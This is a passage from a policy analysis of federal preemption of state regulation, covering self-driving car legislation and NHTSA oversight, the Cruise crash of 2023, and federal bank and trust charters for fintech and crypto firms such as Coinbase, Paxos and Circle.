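Mobile carriers accepted a real federal regulator in exchange for relief from state control of prices and entry. The 1993 law does best on the sequence test, because existing state price rules could stay in force while the FCC reviewed them. It does less well on the addition test, because the FCC soon excused carriers from filing their prices and left most price-setting to competition. That choice was defensible in a market with new competitors, and the FCC kept the authority it later used to impose 911 duties.

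## Self-driving cars

The FCC could not block state broadband rules because it had given up its own authority over broadband. By contrast, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety agency, has the authority to set safety standards for self-driving software but has not set any. Some states require permits, which partly make up for the lack of federal standards, and the industry has spent a decade asking the federal government to limit what states can require.

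### Who regulates a car with no driver

Under a system that dates from 1966, NHTSA regulates the vehicle and the states regulate the driver. NHTSA writes standards for equipment such as brakes, lights and airbags, but it does not approve new models before they go on sale. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the standards. NHTSA can later buy a car, test it and order a recall if it fails a standard or has a safety defect. States license drivers, register vehicles, require insurance and write traffic laws.

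Driving software is part of a vehicle's design, so a state that regulates it seems to be doing NHTSA's job. But the software also replaces a licensed driver, and a state that ignored it would be letting untested software drive on its roads. California requires permits to test and deploy driverless cars. Arizona requires only notice before testing, and Florida limits manufacturers' liability while setting basic safety and insurance requirements, according to Phelps' *NHTSA Proposes New Rule for Notice and Comment*.

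Federal law does little to stop states from making such rules. When a federal safety standard covers an aspect of a vehicle's performance, any state standard for that aspect must be identical. No state can set its own stopping distance for passenger cars, for instance. But as Sidley's *NHTSA Proposes Sweeping Voluntary Program for Vehicles With Automated Driving Systems* (2024) explains, a self-driving car is legal if it meets the existing federal standards, and none of them sets performance requirements for driving software. California's permits therefore don't conflict with any federal standard. To displace them, the industry needs a new NHTSA standard or Act of Congress.

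Companies also had a reason to seek federal action that was unrelated to state regulation. The federal standards assume a human driver, and the brake standard requires a foot pedal. A company that wants to sell cars without pedals needs an exemption, which covers up to 2,500 vehicles a year. This mattered less to Waymo, Google's sister company, whose robotaxis kept their steering wheels.

### The SELF DRIVE Act of 2017

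In December 2015 California's Department of Motor Vehicles published draft rules that would have required a licensed driver in every self-driving car. Google wanted to remove the driver. Three months later the head of its car project, Chris Urmson, told a Senate committee that differing state laws would make running self-driving cars across state lines unworkable. He asked Congress to give the Department of Transportation new power to approve such cars.

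The House passed the SELF DRIVE Act by voice vote in September 2017. The bill would have barred states from regulating the "design, construction, or performance" of self-driving vehicles unless their rules were identical to federal standards. Unlike existing law, this ban would have applied even where no federal standard existed. States would have kept their powers over registration, licensing, insurance and traffic, but could not have used them to restrict design or performance unreasonably. Groups representing state governments worried about the word "performance" because it could cover how a car behaves in traffic.

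In return, manufacturers would have had to file safety assessment certifications explaining how they had addressed safety. NHTSA would have had two years to write the rule on their contents, and until then companies would have sent letters based on its voluntary guidance. Under the bill, NHTSA could not make a company wait for a review of its filing before putting cars on the road. Companies would also have had to write cybersecurity and privacy plans. The cap on exemptions would have risen to 25,000 vehicles per manufacturer in the first year, 50,000 in the second and 100,000 in the third and fourth.

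The Senate counterpart, the AV START Act, cleared its committee in October 2017 but never got a floor vote. Its supporters hoped to pass it without a long debate, but any senator could block that. In March 2018 five Democratic senators objected, partly because the bill would have displaced state safety rules indefinitely even if federal standards never followed. That month an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Trial lawyers also wanted a guarantee that injured passengers could go to court instead of private arbitration. A last attempt to attach the bill to a spending package failed in December 2018.

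Some supporters still blame trial lawyers. In an opinion column, *Why are trial lawyers blocking robot cars?*, Carney (2026) calls the industry that profits from car accidents the biggest obstacle to safer cars. That profit motive may explain some of the opposition, but a later crash in San Francisco showed that the senators' objection to preemption without a federal standard was serious.

### The Cruise crash of 2 October 2023

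Cruise, a robotaxi company controlled by General Motors, ran driverless cars in San Francisco with permits from California's DMV and Public Utilities Commission. On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision, and the car tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

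Cruise met regulators the next day but did not tell them about the dragging. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, found that staff had tried to show the full video, that a poor internet connection had interrupted it in some meetings, and that nobody had mentioned the dragging aloud. More than 100 employees already knew about it. Cruise also left the dragging out of its first written reports to NHTSA. The DMV said it did not receive the full video until 13 October.

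| Date | Who acted | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 16 October 2023 | NHTSA | Opened an investigation into how Cruise cars behaved near pedestrians |
| 24 October 2023 | California DMV | Suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and deployment |
| 7 November 2023 | Cruise | Recalled 950 cars under NHTSA's system to change their software |
| June 2024 | California Public Utilities Commission | Imposed a $112,500 penalty for withholding information |
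| 30 September 2024 | NHTSA | Imposed a $1.5 million penalty for incomplete crash reports |
| 14 November 2024 | Federal prosecutors | Announced a $500,000 fine and a deferred prosecution agreement over a false report |

California took Cruise's driverless cars off its roads 22 days after the crash. The DMV's main grounds were that the cars were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Two days later, Cruise paused its driverless service nationwide, including in Texas, which at the time did not require a permit that the state could suspend.

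NHTSA's response was slower than California's but broader. It had opened an investigation before California acted, the recall covered Cruise's cars in every state, and the federal penalties were much larger than the state's. But the penalties came about a year after the crash, and Cruise held no federal permit that NHTSA could suspend while it investigated. To force a recall, NHTSA would have had to establish a defect.

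California's record before the crash was less impressive. In August 2023 the utilities commission let Cruise expand its paid service despite warnings from San Francisco officials that robotaxis were getting in the way of fire engines. A week later a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and the DMV had Cruise halve its fleet. The permits did not prevent the October crash, but they let the state respond quickly. They also gave Cruise an incentive to be honest with the DMV, although it was not strong enough.

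Industry groups respond to the case for state permits by pointing out that state rules vary. This is a real difficulty for a company whose vehicles cross state borders, especially if one state requires a human on board and the next does not. The groups also argue that the fault in the Cruise car was in its software, and that federal engineers, who can see data from every state, can judge a design better than a motor vehicle department can. Both are good arguments for a federal standard, but weaker ones for removing state permits before that standard exists, because NHTSA's engineers had no performance standard for judging Cruise's software.

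More states may want such powers. Texas passed a law in 2025 that requires driverless-vehicle companies to get state authorisation. In the spring of 2026, one Waymo car tried to go the wrong way in a Houston carpool lane and another drove into floodwater in Texas, according to ABC13 Houston's *New state law aims to create safety guidelines for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

### AV STEP and the federal programmes of 2025 and 2026

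In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, NHTSA proposed AV STEP, a voluntary program that would have let companies submit their self-driving cars for federal review (*ADS-Equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program*, 2025). Participants would have had to use an independent assessor and report data, much of it for publication. In exchange, they could have gained exemptions from vehicle standards, but not from state rules.

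NHTSA withdrew the proposal in June 2026. One reason was that few companies were likely to join, according to Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents carmakers, warned that for most applicants the reporting burden would outweigh the benefits. Another industry group saw no "meaningful regulatory or safety benefits" in the proposal. The National Safety Council, a safety charity, wanted the scheme to be mandatory. Commenters also disagreed about the role of the states, and some in the industry asked for a uniform federal programme.

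A month later, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy asked Congress for a voluntary pilot programme "with preemptive authority to avoid a patchwork of State laws" (Fischer, 2026, *Green Lights and Red Flags*). Duffy also wanted to make safety management systems mandatory and to share data nationally, so he was not asking only for deregulation. But the new programme would offer companies protection from state laws, which AV STEP had not.

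NHTSA has made it easier to sell cars without manual controls. In July 2026 it let Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years. It has also proposed dropping the brake pedal requirement for cars that only software can drive. These cars would still have to meet the current stopping distances. NHTSA says that once it has updated this and several other standards, companies may no longer need individual exemptions. The cap on exempt vehicles, which took up much of the 2017 debate, would then matter much less.

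Rules for how the software drives are further off. In a July 2026 letter, NHTSA told developers it had found "a clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with police and other emergency crews. Some had driven into emergency scenes or blocked ambulances. NHTSA called such cars a danger to the public but set no standard for them, instead asking the companies to bring proposals to a meeting. In response, Representative Kevin Mullin of California introduced a bill that would require an emergency hotline and let officials order driverless cars to stay out of an area.

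NHTSA is paying for a three-year, $5 million partnership with an engineering standards group to develop a national performance standard. A planned rulemaking on performance tests would begin with a request for public comment on how to assess the software. The Department of Transportation published a national strategy for automated vehicles in September, but the strategy creates no binding duties (Holland & Knight, 2026).

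### The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026

Representative Bob Latta of Ohio introduced a new SELF DRIVE Act in February 2026. Bill Sponsor's *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026) gives the full text. Before selling a self-driving car, a manufacturer would need a "safety case", a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for its intended use. The safety case would have to support the manufacturer's conclusion that the car posed no "unreasonable risk" of accidents, death or injury. It would have to describe the hardware and software, the conditions in which the car can drive, the hazard analysis, how the car detects pedestrians, emergency vehicles and school buses, and how it obeys state and local traffic laws.

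This is a heavier duty than the 2017 bill imposed, and NHTSA could fine companies that broke it. But the manufacturer would judge its own safety case, which NHTSA would see only on request, and the bill does not require the agency's approval before a car goes on sale. NHTSA would have until 30 September 2027 to turn the duty into a formal safety standard. If it missed the deadline, it would only have to explain the delay to Congress.

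The preemption clause is narrower than the 2017 clause. It bars states from prohibiting the manufacture, sale or introduction into commerce of a self-driving car whose maker has developed a safety case. States would keep their powers over traffic, registration, inspection, insurance and general consumer protection, and could enforce requirements identical to the new federal duties. The clause does not mention permits to operate driverless cars. California could argue that its permits govern use on the road and so are not preempted. A company could answer that refusing to let a robotaxi carry passengers prohibits it "in part" from entering commerce. A court would probably have to decide.

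The clause also bars states from requiring their own crash reports. Companies would report to a federal database within 30 days of a crash or 10 days of learning about it, whichever is later, and state agencies would have access to the data. Under that rule, Cruise's report on the San Francisco crash would have been due on 1 November 2023, eight days after California suspended the company's permits. California could have adopted an identical reporting rule, but not one with an earlier deadline.

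The Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association praised the bill, according to AlgeriaTech's *A Decade of Failed Attempts Ends With H.R.7390*. A separate draft from the committee's chairman would have raised the exemption cap to 90,000 vehicles a year. Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026) reported that a group representing Waymo and carmakers had pushed for the SELF DRIVE Act despite union resistance. Brooks (2026), testifying for the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, expressed "grave concerns" about what the testimony called a broad and unnecessary assertion of federal authority.

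On 10 February 2026 a House subcommittee advanced the bill by 12 votes to 11. Smart Cities Dive (2026) reported that Debbie Dingell, a Michigan Democrat who had co-sponsored the bill, withdrew her support and voted no, though she expected an eventual bipartisan deal. Every other Democrat on the panel opposed it. Legis1's *House Markup Hearing Advances 12 Auto Safety Bills* reports that they thought it premature to displace the states' authority over safety.

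Driverless trucks had more bipartisan support. In May a different House committee voted 62–2 for the BUILD America 250 Act, a five-year transport bill. The bill would require truck makers to show that a driverless truck is at least as safe as one with a human driver (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026, *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles*). A human would still have to ride in trucks carrying hazardous materials and in vehicles mainly carrying children.

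The truck bill would also extend an existing form of preemption to driverless trucks. Federal truck regulators can review a state safety law that is stricter than the federal rule, and can override it if, for example, it has no safety benefit or unreasonably burdens trade between states. The state law stays in force until they do so. This makes it harder for the federal government to preempt a state law before considering it.

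| Proposal | What the company would have to do | Effect on state law | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SELF DRIVE Act, 2017 | File a safety assessment, with no wait for review | Bars rules on design, construction or performance | Died in the Senate in 2018 |
| AV STEP, 2025 | If it joined, report data and use an independent assessor | None | Withdrawn in June 2026 |
| SELF DRIVE Act, 2026 | Write a safety case and provide it on request | Bars sales bans and separate crash reporting | Passed by a subcommittee only |
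| BUILD America 250 Act, 2026 (trucks) | Show that the truck is at least as safe as one with a human driver | Lets federal regulators override stricter rules after review | Passed by committee; no House vote |

Neither 2026 bill is likely to pass before the current Congress ends in January. *Bury the BUILD Act and start over in 2027* (Davis, 2026) reports that the full House never voted on the truck bill and that Democrats will control the House next year. The Democrat expected to lead the transport committee wants to start from the truck bill's text. Since no Democrat on the subcommittee voted for the SELF DRIVE Act, any new version will probably have to leave the states more power or require more of NHTSA.

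### Can injured people still sue?

The 2026 SELF DRIVE Act has much the same savings clause for injury suits as existing car safety law, and two Supreme Court cases show how far such clauses protect those suits.

Honda won the airbag case, *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), despite that clause. Alexis Geier's Accord was a 1987 model, and the federal standard required only a tenth of that year's cars to have automatic restraints of any kind. Regulators wanted a gradual introduction because they feared the public would turn against airbags if every car had to have them. The Court held, five to four, that a jury verdict effectively requiring airbags in all such cars would have obstructed that plan.

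*Williamson v. Mazda* (2011) looked similar but had the opposite result. Thanh Williamson died in a 1993 Mazda minivan while wearing a lap belt in a middle-row aisle seat. Her family argued that Mazda should have fitted a lap-and-shoulder belt. The federal standard let carmakers choose either kind for that seat, so Mazda relied on *Geier*. The Court unanimously let the suit proceed. Regulators had offered the choice mainly because shoulder belts for those seats seemed too expensive for the benefit, and they had no wider goal that depended on carmakers fitting different belts. If such a cost judgement were enough to block lawsuits, almost every federal minimum standard would also act as a maximum.

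Together, the cases mean that a federal regulation that gives companies a choice blocks a lawsuit over that choice only if preserving it was an important aim of the regulation. A maker of self-driving cars could argue that Congress wanted companies to try different designs, and that a jury should not condemn a design the company had justified in its safety case. Under *Williamson*, the company would have to show more than that the law let it choose the design. The argument would be even harder to make today, because there is no federal standard for driving software.

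Even where lawsuits survive, they don't fully replace a permit, since a court case can take years and many end in private settlements.

### How much did the industry want to escape the states?

Google took its request to Congress three months after California proposed to require a driver in self-driving cars, and this timing suggests defensive preemption. But carmakers would have needed federal permission to remove pedals and steering wheels even if no state had acted, so their interest in a higher exemption cap is poor evidence that they wanted to avoid state law.

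AV STEP is the closest the industry has come to a test of whether companies would accept federal oversight that left state law alone. Companies showed little interest, but this isn't strong evidence that the lack of preemption put them off, because the scheme offered them little else. They could already run compliant cars without joining, and NHTSA was making exemptions easier to get by other means. If Congress creates Duffy's pilot programme with similar reporting duties and many companies join, it will be easier to conclude that preemption made the difference.

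The 2017 bill does badly on the addition test because it required little more than a description of what companies were already doing. The 2026 bill does better. Its safety case requirement would probably add little work for Waymo and the driverless truck company Aurora, which had already published accounts of how they build their safety cases, but it would also bind less careful companies.

The exit test is of limited use here because no company yet holds a federal status that shields it from state permits. Zoox sought its exemption even though the exemption does not replace the permits California requires. It evidently wanted federal permission for a vehicle designed without a steering wheel or pedals.

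The biggest weakness of both SELF DRIVE bills is that they would displace state rules before federal standards were ready to replace them. The 2017 version would have displaced state rules immediately and given NHTSA two years to specify the required paperwork. Under the 2026 version, states would lose the power to block a car as soon as its maker had written a safety case, and NHTSA would not have to recommend further standards to Congress for up to four years. Congress could close this gap by keeping state permits in force until a federal performance standard takes effect. Companies that mainly want one good national test should find that acceptable, though they would face differing state rules for longer.

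## Federal charters for fintech and crypto companies

The federal government has chartered national banks since the Civil War, so financial companies that want to avoid state permits have a federal licence to apply for, unlike self-driving car companies. In the past decade, online lenders, payment apps and crypto firms have all sought versions of that charter suited to businesses that differ from an ordinary bank's.

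A fintech or crypto company that moves customers' money generally needs a money transmitter licence in every state except Montana, and each state can examine it and demand a separate bond. An online lender also needs lending licences in most states and must keep to each state's limit on interest. A national bank needs none of these licences. Since a 1978 Supreme Court decision, national banks have also been able to charge borrowers in any state the interest rate their home state allows. A federal charter therefore removes both duplicated paperwork and other states' limits on interest, and it is rarely clear from an application which of the two mattered more to the company.

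### The fintech charter that nobody used

In December 2016 the OCC, which charters national banks, proposed a charter for financial technology ("fintech") companies that lend or make payments but take no deposits. It relied on its own 2003 rule on special-purpose banks. The agency had first wanted that rule to let such a bank limit itself to any activity within "the business of banking", but commenters thought that too broad, according to the OCC's *National Bank Chartering* (2026). The final rule required the bank to do at least one of receiving deposits, paying checks or lending money, so an online lender seemed to qualify by lending alone.

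Without insured deposits, the company would also have avoided the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Community Reinvestment Act, which requires banks to serve lower-income neighbourhoods. The OCC said it would instead set its own conditions on capital, liquidity and financial inclusion.

The Conference of State Bank Supervisors, which represents state regulators, and New York's Department of Financial Services each sued the OCC in 2017. Judges dismissed both suits as premature because the OCC had not yet decided to accept fintech charter applications. It began accepting them on 31 July 2018, and both plaintiffs sued again. New York argued that under the National Bank Act the business of banking necessarily includes taking deposits. A federal district judge agreed in 2019 and set aside the 2003 rule as it applied to fintech companies that don't take deposits.

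In 2021 the Second Circuit reversed that decision without ruling on whether the charter was legal. New York had said it stood to lose both its control over interest rates and the fees it collects from licensed firms. The court held that the state had not yet suffered any harm, because it could not identify an applicant that was about to escape its rules.

The state supervisors sued for a third time in December 2020, after the online lender Figure applied for a national charter without deposit insurance. Figure later added insurance to its application, and the supervisors dropped the case. No company ever opened under the fintech charter.

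The lawsuits explain much of this, since few investors would back a bank whose charter a court might cancel. The charter also lacked two things these companies wanted: insured deposits, which are a cheap source of money to lend, and a guaranteed account at the Federal Reserve, which gives direct access to the payment system. Preemption was the charter's main attraction, but it did not outweigh these drawbacks.

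### Full bank charters and partner banks

Some companies took on the full duties of a bank. Varo, a mobile banking app, opened a national bank in 2020 after about three years of work, which its chief executive estimated cost nearly $100 million. SoFi, which began by refinancing student loans, bought a small California bank and won federal approval in January 2022. Both had to obtain deposit insurance and comply with the Community Reinvestment Act. The Federal Reserve also began supervising SoFi's parent company, and the OCC barred SoFi's bank from crypto business without prior consent.

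SoFi told investors that it expected deposits to make its loans cheaper to fund. It also gained relief from state licensing, but a company that wanted only that relief could have applied for the fintech charter and avoided much of the supervision.

Most online lenders instead used a partner bank's federal privileges. New York, for example, generally caps interest at 16 percent for lenders without a state licence, while Utah lets lenders and borrowers agree on any rate. A 1980 federal law lets insured state banks, like national banks, charge borrowers in other states the rates their home state allows. A Utah bank can therefore lend to a New Yorker at 30 percent. A fintech company finds the borrower, runs the software that assesses the application and often buys the loan a few days later.

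In *Madden v. Midland Funding* (2015), the Second Circuit held that a company that bought debt from a national bank could not rely on the bank's exemption from New York's cap on interest rates. Colleen Honigsberg, Robert Jackson and Richard Squire found that online lenders made fewer loans to riskier borrowers in New York and Connecticut after the ruling. The cap protected people from expensive loans, but some of them probably could not borrow elsewhere.

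Federal regulators responded in 2020 with rules under which an interest rate that is legal when a bank makes a loan stays legal after the bank sells the loan. The OCC also issued a rule that a bank counts as the true lender if its name is on the loan agreement or it funds the loan. Congress repealed that rule in 2021, so states can still argue that the bank is not the true lender. Colorado had already used this argument against two online lenders, which agreed in 2020 to keep interest rates on their loans there at or below 36 percent.

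Relying on partner banks can also put customers' money at risk. Synapse, which kept records linking payment apps to their partner banks, went bankrupt in April 2024, and more than 100,000 people lost access to their money. A court-appointed trustee estimated that the accounts were $65 million to $96 million short. Deposit insurance did not cover the shortfall because no bank had failed.

### New York's BitLicense and the first federal trust banks

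In 2015, New York created the first state licence specifically for crypto companies. According to the law firm Carter Ledyard, a crypto company can apply for this "BitLicense" or for a state charter, usually as a limited purpose trust company, and New York places similar requirements on both. Several exchanges, including Kraken, left the state rather than apply. *New York BitLicense*, a guide by the consultant Faisal Khan, estimates that approval takes 12 to 30 months or more and that the first year costs $500,000 to $2 million.

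A trust company holds or manages property for other people. Congress confirmed in 1978 that the OCC may charter a national bank limited to "the operations of a trust company and activities related thereto". These banks usually have no deposit insurance, and most do not take deposits. In January 2021, the OCC approved the first such charter for a crypto company, Anchorage, which stores digital assets for institutions and converted from a South Dakota trust charter.

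Fifteen months later the OCC ordered Anchorage to fix its controls against money laundering, including its customer checks and monitoring of suspicious transactions. It lifted the order in August 2025. The episode counts both for and against federal chartering, because the OCC had approved a bank that could not yet meet the agency's conditions, but it found the failure early and kept the bank under the order for more than three years.

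The OCC's conditions for Coinbase, the largest US crypto exchange, allow a closer comparison with the BitLicense. *Corporate Decision #1370* (2026) sets out those conditions. The main sources for New York's rules are the New York Department of Financial Services' *Virtual Currencies* and its section on *Custody and protection of customer assets*.

| Duty | New York BitLicense | Coinbase's federal trust charter |
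|---|---|---|
| Capital | Set firm by firm, with no published minimum | At least $60 million for three years, at least half in liquid assets |
| Money to keep running or wind down | No fixed amount | A further 180 days of expenses in liquid assets, for three years |
| Customers' assets | A bond or trust account, generally at least $500,000, and customers' coins held in full | Fiduciary duties towards custody customers |
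| Changes to the business | State's prior approval for material changes | 60 days' notice and the OCC's consent for three years |
| Executives and directors | Background checks on application | OCC's consent to each appointment for three years |
| Money laundering and cyber security | Detailed programmes for both | Programmes for both before opening |
| Disclosures and complaints | Specific rules for crypto customers | No equivalent among the charter's conditions |

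The federal charter has stricter requirements than the BitLicense for the company's finances and management, but looser ones for its dealings with ordinary customers. This is partly because Coinbase's trust bank will mainly store assets for institutions. New York sets capital requirements firm by firm, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether the trust bank's $60 million minimum is more than Coinbase's existing New York trust company had to hold. In its *Application to the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency* (2025), Coinbase reported $245.7 billion in custody, about 4,000 times that minimum. Those assets belong to customers and the capital is meant to absorb the bank's own losses, so customers' safety depends much more on whether the bank keeps their assets separate and secure.

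### The GENIUS Act

The *GENIUS Act*, which President Trump signed on 18 July 2025, sets federal rules for businesses that issue payment stablecoins. These are digital tokens for making payments that the issuer promises to redeem at a fixed value, such as a dollar. Issuers need approval from a state or federal regulator, with some exceptions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Stablecoin Legislation* (2026).

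A stablecoin issuer must hold at least a dollar of reserves for every dollar of its stablecoins. If the issuer fails, holders have first claim on the reserves and a priority claim on its other assets for any shortfall, according to the National Law Review. An accounting firm must examine the issuer's reserve report each month, and the chief executive and chief financial officer must certify it. A false certification can bring criminal penalties, according to Katten's *Payment Stablecoins Get Smart or GENIUS Like*.

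Companies with up to $10 billion of stablecoins outstanding can choose state regulation if the state's rules are substantially similar to the federal ones. Larger state issuers must generally move to federal oversight, which the OCC and the state share if the issuer is not a bank. State regulators fear that the state option will narrow in practice. Law360's *States Concerned By Treasury's 'OCC-Centric' Stablecoin Plan* reported that they urged the Treasury in June 2026 not to rely only on the OCC's standards when judging whether state rules qualify.

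The Act overrides any state requirement for a licence or charter when a federal regulator has approved the issuer. An issuer with one state's approval can also operate in other states on much the same terms as a federal issuer. States therefore lose the power to decide who may issue stablecoins within their borders. Their consumer protection laws still apply, including the right to sue under common law, so they can still punish a company that deceives people there.

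These are real duties, but they add less for some companies than for others. Since 2022, New York had required the stablecoin issuers it supervised to hold full reserves and provide monthly accountants' reports. The federal rules on reserves were therefore familiar to Paxos, which issued stablecoins under a New York charter, and mattered more for issuers that New York did not supervise.

### New charters in 2025 and 2026

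On 12 December 2025 the OCC conditionally approved trust charters for five crypto firms. Circle and Ripple would create new banks, while BitGo, Fidelity Digital Assets and Paxos would convert from state trust companies, according to Steptoe's *OCC conditionally approves five national trust bank charter applications*. Axios' *OCC conditionally approves 5 crypto firms for national trust bank charters* (2025) reported that traditional banks had fought hard against the approvals. By late February 2026 the OCC had approved three more applications, from the payments company Stripe, Protego and Crypto.com's parent company, according to ICBA (2026), the community banks' trade group, which disapproved of them.

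Circle received final approval on 10 July, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *OCC's Recent Charter Approvals Signal Momentum for Digital-Asset Bank Charters* (2026). Its bank will at first store assets only for Circle and its affiliates, Bacudo reported in *Circle wins OCC approval for digital asset trust bank* (2026). When the OCC conditionally approved the bank, Circle was seeking a separate New York trust charter for the company that would issue its stablecoin, USDC.

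Other firms gave up state licences after they converted to federal charters. ICIJ's *Trump administration curbs state oversight of crypto industry* reports that Fidelity Digital Assets told Maine it no longer needed its money transmitter licence there. Paxos gave up its New York licence a few months after settling with the state over failures in its anti-money-laundering controls, for which it had committed more than $40 million to penalties and improvements. The OCC required Paxos to set aside millions for the compliance work in the settlement, but New York lost much of its power to check that work.

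### Coinbase and the states

Coinbase pursued preemption and a charter at about the same time. In April 2025, Oregon sued the company for selling unregistered securities, two months after the federal Securities and Exchange Commission had dropped a similar case. Coinbase moved the lawsuit to federal court in June and sued Oregon's governor in July. Oregon's attorney general, Dan Rayfield, defended the state's suit by saying that federal regulators were retreating from enforcement and leaving states to fill the gaps, according to Digital Money Box's *Coinbase Urges DOJ to Block Conflicting State Crypto Rules*.

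Ten states had already acted against Coinbase in 2023 over its staking service, through which customers commit coins to help run a blockchain and earn a reward. Several of those states later dropped their cases. New York had also fined the company $50 million in January 2023 for weak controls against money laundering.

In August 2025, the federal government asked for examples of harmful state laws, and the responses included the banks' complaints about escrow interest. States were still adding to their crypto rules at the time. Goodwin's *State regulators increase regulations of crypto exchanges despite industry pushback* (2025) lists Illinois, which had just given its financial regulator authority over exchanges, and Louisiana, which requires a separate crypto licence, as New York does.

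Coinbase replied to the request on 15 September. The Block's *Coinbase urges DOJ to establish uniform crypto oversight amid state-level conflicts* (2025) reported that the company asked for federal preemption of state rules that conflict with national crypto policy and urged the Justice Department to support legislation that would provide it.

One of Coinbase's complaints concerned a Maine rule that required crypto firms to verify who owned certain digital wallets before customers could send money to them. The state wanted to stop people from paying scammers by mistake. Coinbase suggested that the rule was unconstitutional and threatened customers' privacy. Maine later replaced it with a narrower rule that covers only customers who say they are sending money to themselves, which is common in investment scams. Coinbase's complaint seems to have had some merit, and the state corrected its rule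 without federal preemption.

Coinbase applied for a federal trust charter on 3 October, eighteen days after its letter. It said it had "no intention of becoming a bank" and wanted to expand in payments (Bloomberg Law, *Coinbase Seeks OCC Trust Charter to Grow Payments Business*, 2025). The OCC conditionally approved the application on 2 April 2026, and Coinbase had final approval by 9 November (Dent, *Coinbase receives approval to become a chartered trust bank*, 2026).

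The charter gives Coinbase less protection from the states than it requested in its letter. The charter covers the trust bank, while other Coinbase companies will run the exchange and provide staking. Under Dodd-Frank, the bank's exemption from state law does not extend to those companies, so the charter would not have ended Oregon's lawsuit.

### The market-structure bill

In its letter, Coinbase named the CLARITY Act as one bill that could preempt state law. The bill would set federal rules for trading most crypto assets and divide their oversight between two federal agencies. The version the House passed in July 2025 would have kept states from requiring their own securities registration for many crypto offerings.

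Securities law has long combined federal and state regulation, and states have often brought fraud cases that federal regulators did not. Public Citizen's *Letter to Congress Crypto Preemption* objects that past crypto bills, including the CLARITY Act, had no clause preserving state law. A letter published by the Iowa Attorney General accepts that Congress may deliberately preempt state crypto law, but warns that overbroad preemption could leave consumers without protection against local risks.

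On 15 September 2026 the Clarity Act won 49 votes in the Senate, 11 short of the 60 it needed to advance. Every Democrat and four Republicans opposed it, according to CBS News' *Senate fails to advance Clarity Act amid Democratic concerns about crypto bill* (2026). Crypto exchanges therefore still have no general federal licence that would replace their state ones.

### Are these trust banks lawful and safe?

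The state supervisors' main objection to the new trust banks resembles their argument against the fintech charter. They say Congress allowed a national bank to operate without insured deposits only if it works mainly as a fiduciary, managing property under a strict duty to put the customer first. Many crypto firms only store or move assets. CSBS's *OCC National Bank Chartering* (2026) argues that the OCC may not use the trust charter to create a new class of bank.

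The OCC replies that the statute refers to "the operations of a trust company", not to fiduciary activities, and that ordinary trust companies have long stored assets without acting as fiduciaries. The OCC rewrote its rule in February 2026 to match the statute's wording. The new rule took effect on 1 April, the day before Coinbase received conditional approval. But Coinbase's bank will act as a fiduciary for custody customers anyway.

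The OCC is right that custody is a normal part of trust business. At the end of 2025, the uninsured national trust banks it supervised administered $7.0 trillion, including $1.7 trillion in custody and safekeeping accounts. But the other $5.3 trillion was in fiduciary accounts, so these figures don't establish whether a trust bank may do little or no fiduciary work. The OCC declined to settle that question in its rule and said it would judge each application separately. In CSBS's *OCC Errs in Final Trust Charter Rule* (2026), the group's president, Brandon Milhorn, challenged anyone to read the rule and explain the limits of a national trust bank.

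The community banks' trade group sued the OCC on 2 October, arguing that the agency has no authority to grant trust charters to crypto companies (Williams 2026, *ICBA sues OCC over trust charters*). The case puts 21 charters in doubt, according to *Post-Chevron landscape gives trust bank challengers the edge* (Sanneh 2026). Unlike New York in the fintech case, the banks can point to existing charters. They also benefit from the end of judicial deference to agencies, as the broadband providers did. Community banks have an interest in the outcome because they compete with these companies, but that does not affect what the statute allows.

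State officials also worry about protecting customers. Linda Conti, Maine's consumer credit regulator, told ICIJ that her office will be unable to handle complaints about the new national banks or "ask any questions of these entities". She is largely right about inspections. Under *Cuomo*, a state attorney general can still sue a national bank, but may find it harder to learn of a violation without an examiner's access.

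The companies' best reply is that complying with each state's rules is expensive. Pamela Clegg, a compliance specialist who has worked at banks and crypto firms, told ICIJ that exchanges manage "50 different compliance regimes at once", with repeated examinations and audits. A single examiner could spend more time on a company's actual weaknesses. When commenters raised past enforcement actions against Coinbase's affiliates, the OCC replied that the actions had little connection with the new bank and should be dealt with through supervision. This approach relies heavily on one agency's examiners, and the new banks have not been open long enough to show whether that reliance is justified.

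### Did they want to escape the states?

The evidence of defensive preemption differs by company and by request. Coinbase's letter comes close to it, because the company wrote after a state lawsuit, objected to particular state rules and asked the federal government to override them. Coinbase applied for a charter soon afterwards, but that charter would leave its exchange under state law, so it would have been a poor response to Oregon's lawsuit. Paxos first applied for a federal charter in 2020, long before the latest state laws on exchanges.

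No company had to choose between a federal charter that displaced state licences and the same charter without that benefit, so there is little direct evidence of how much federal regulation companies would accept in exchange for preemption. The closest examples are Varo and SoFi, which accepted much heavier federal duties for a charter whose access to deposits mattered at least as much as preemption. Lenders that worked through partner banks are a stronger example of avoiding state law, because their products often depended on charging more than the borrower's home state allowed.

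The new charters do better on the addition test than the OCC's weak 2004 lending standard did. Coinbase must meet fixed capital and liquidity requirements and get consent for changes to its business. But customers may lose other kinds of protection, such as Maine's scam rule.

Companies that sought federal charters have differed on whether to give up their state licences. Fidelity's surrender of its Maine licence suggests that it valued relief from state supervision. Paxos gave up its New York charter, but this is weaker evidence of such a motive because converting to a national charter replaces the state one. Coinbase said in April 2026 that it would keep its New York licence, and Circle sought a New York charter for its main product while it was creating a federal bank. Coinbase and Circle may want New York's approval because customers and business partners trust it, or as a fallback if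 a court cancels their federal charters.

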